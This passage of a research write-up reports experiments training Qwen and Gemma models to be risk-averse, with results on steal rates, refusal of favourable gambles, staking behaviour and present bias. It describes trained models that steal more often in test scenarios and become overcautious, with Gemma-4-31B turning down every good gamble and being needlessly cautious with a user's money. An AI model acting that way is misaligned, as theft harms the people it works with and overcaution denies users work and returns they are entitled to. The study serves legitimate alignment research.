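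The result for Gemma-4-31B is harder to explain that way. Its steal rate more than doubled after character training, while its choices at high stakes became far less risk-neutral. All 12 trained versions stole more often than the untrained model, and the versions that cooperated most also tended to steal most. The constitution itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because the same model stole only 5% of the time with the constitution in its prompt. Training apparently taught the model to be cautious but not to judge when caution is appropriate.

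### Good gambles and whole budgets

A calibration test measures overcaution more clearly. Each of its 64 questions offers a favourable gamble that an agent with λ = 0.01 should accept but an agent with λ = 0.1 should refuse. Before training, all four models accepted every gamble. After character training, the two Qwen models still accepted 97% and 98% of the gambles, but Gemma-4-12B accepted 59% and Gemma-4-31B accepted none.

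The two Gemma failures seem to have different causes. With the constitution in its prompt, Gemma-4-12B accepted only 58% of the gambles, so it was already overcautious before training. Gemma-4-31B accepted all of them with the prompt but none after training, so its caution is a failure to learn its target behavior.

Another test removed the menu of options and asked what percentage of a budget to put into a gamble. The right answer for λ = 0.01 ranged from 8% to 69%, with a median of 13%. Dhoot and colleagues sorted the answers by whether they were closest to the right amount, to the overcautious amount or to the whole budget. These are the shares closest to the whole budget:

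| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Tie training | Preference pairs | Character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86% | 98% | 42% | 25% | 12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80% | 94% | 89% | 81% | 8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 78% | 38% | 52% | 64% | 23% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88% | 69% | 48% | 94% | 0% |

Models trained on demonstrations often staked everything, even when they had learned to choose safely from a menu of options. The untrained models did the same, so in most cases the training had failed to carry over to the new format rather than making the models reckless.

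Character-trained Gemma-4-31B, by contrast, staked too little. Its median stake was 0%, and all its answers were closest to the overcautious amount. The character-trained Qwen models did best, with 75% and 86% of their answers closest to the right amount.

Written calculation may explain much of this difference. In the budget test, the median response from character-trained Gemma-4-31B was 2 tokens (word fragments) long, compared with 764 for the same model using the constitution as a prompt. The Qwen models typically wrote thousands of tokens. They may have done worse on the original benchmark partly because its instructions are to think briefly and return only the label of the chosen option. A next experiment could test whether Gemma-4-31B accepts the good gambles again when made to write out its calculations before answering.

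For each model, the researchers picked the constitution with the highest cooperation rate on questions that can't penalise excessive caution. For Gemma-4-31B, that was the version with the highest steal rate of the 12. Including some good gambles when choosing between versions might have avoided this problem. The main average for the new formats leaves out the calibration test. With all five formats weighted equally, the trained Gemma-4-31B would score 60%, slightly below the untrained model's 62%, while Qwen3.8-27B would score 96%.

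### Side effects of character training

Preference for immediate reward rose in all four models. Dhoot and colleagues measured it with 1,000 two-option questions. Averaged over the 12 constitutions, the share of answers favouring immediate reward changed as follows:

| Model | Before training | After training | After training on an unrelated character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55% | 68% | 63% |
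| Qwen3.8-27B | 33% | 72% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25% | 43% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7% | 26% | 6% |

The unrelated character looks after a small town's mineral collection, and its constitution doesn't mention risk. Training on this character also raised the preference in the Qwen models, so some of their increase may come from character training in general. In the Gemma models, most or all of the increase seems to come from the traits about risk and resources.

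This could make it harder to pay AIs for work that people can't check straight away, such as safety research. Forethought suggests paying for such work later. At a discount rate of 10% a year, an offer worth $394 today would have to rise to about $633 if the AI were paid in five years. At 50% a year, it would have to rise to nearly $3,000.

The risk-averse models showed little sign of avoiding difficult situations in general. When Dhoot and colleagues let the models leave uncomfortable conversations, the models did so less than 1% of the time. Their scores on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, also barely changed.

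The models differed in how cautious they were with a user's money. Gemma-4-31B with character training made the CARA choice in 26% of questions about a user's money, close to the untrained model's 21%, so it was cautious mostly with its own resources. With tie training, the rate was 81%. Character training raised Gemma-4-12B's rate from 23% to 57%. Some of these increases may reflect better choices, because the questions include overcautious options as well as reckless ones. But a model that is as cautious with a client's money as with its own could be a poor adviser to someone who wants to take more risk.

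### Stated choices and behaviour at work

In all of these tests, the model chooses in an imaginary situation, usually with the options and their probabilities supplied. An agent doing real work has to find the options and estimate the probabilities itself. Even with the right λ, it could be overcautious because it overestimates the chance of failure. One of Dhoot and colleagues' tests replaces the numbers with words such as "likely", and in another the model acts through a software tool, but both present a single choice between prepared options.

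Most of the questions also leave out forms of overcaution that matter to users. The menus have no option to do nothing, although a timid agent might fail at a real task that way. The studies didn't count unfinished jobs, unnecessary requests for permission or refusals of harmless requests. The general-knowledge scores don't measure these problems either, since a model can answer exam questions correctly and still be reluctant to act.

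We also don't know how typical the worst result is. Dhoot and colleagues used models with 9 to 31 billion parameters and trained each version once, so another run of Gemma-4-31B might accept more of the good gambles. The result does show that a model can describe itself as risk-averse in answer to almost every relevant question, choose well at enormous stakes and still turn down every small gamble it should take.

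Researchers could test whether this training makes a model overcautious at work by giving trained and untrained copies the same long tasks, such as fixing software or managing a small budget for a client. Some clients would ask for caution and others for the highest average result. If the trained copy finished fewer tasks, or played safe for clients who wanted the highest average result, its caution would have spread beyond its own resources. Repeating the tasks with different pay schemes would also test Thornley and MacAskill's claim that the right pay can make a cautious AI work boldly for someone else.
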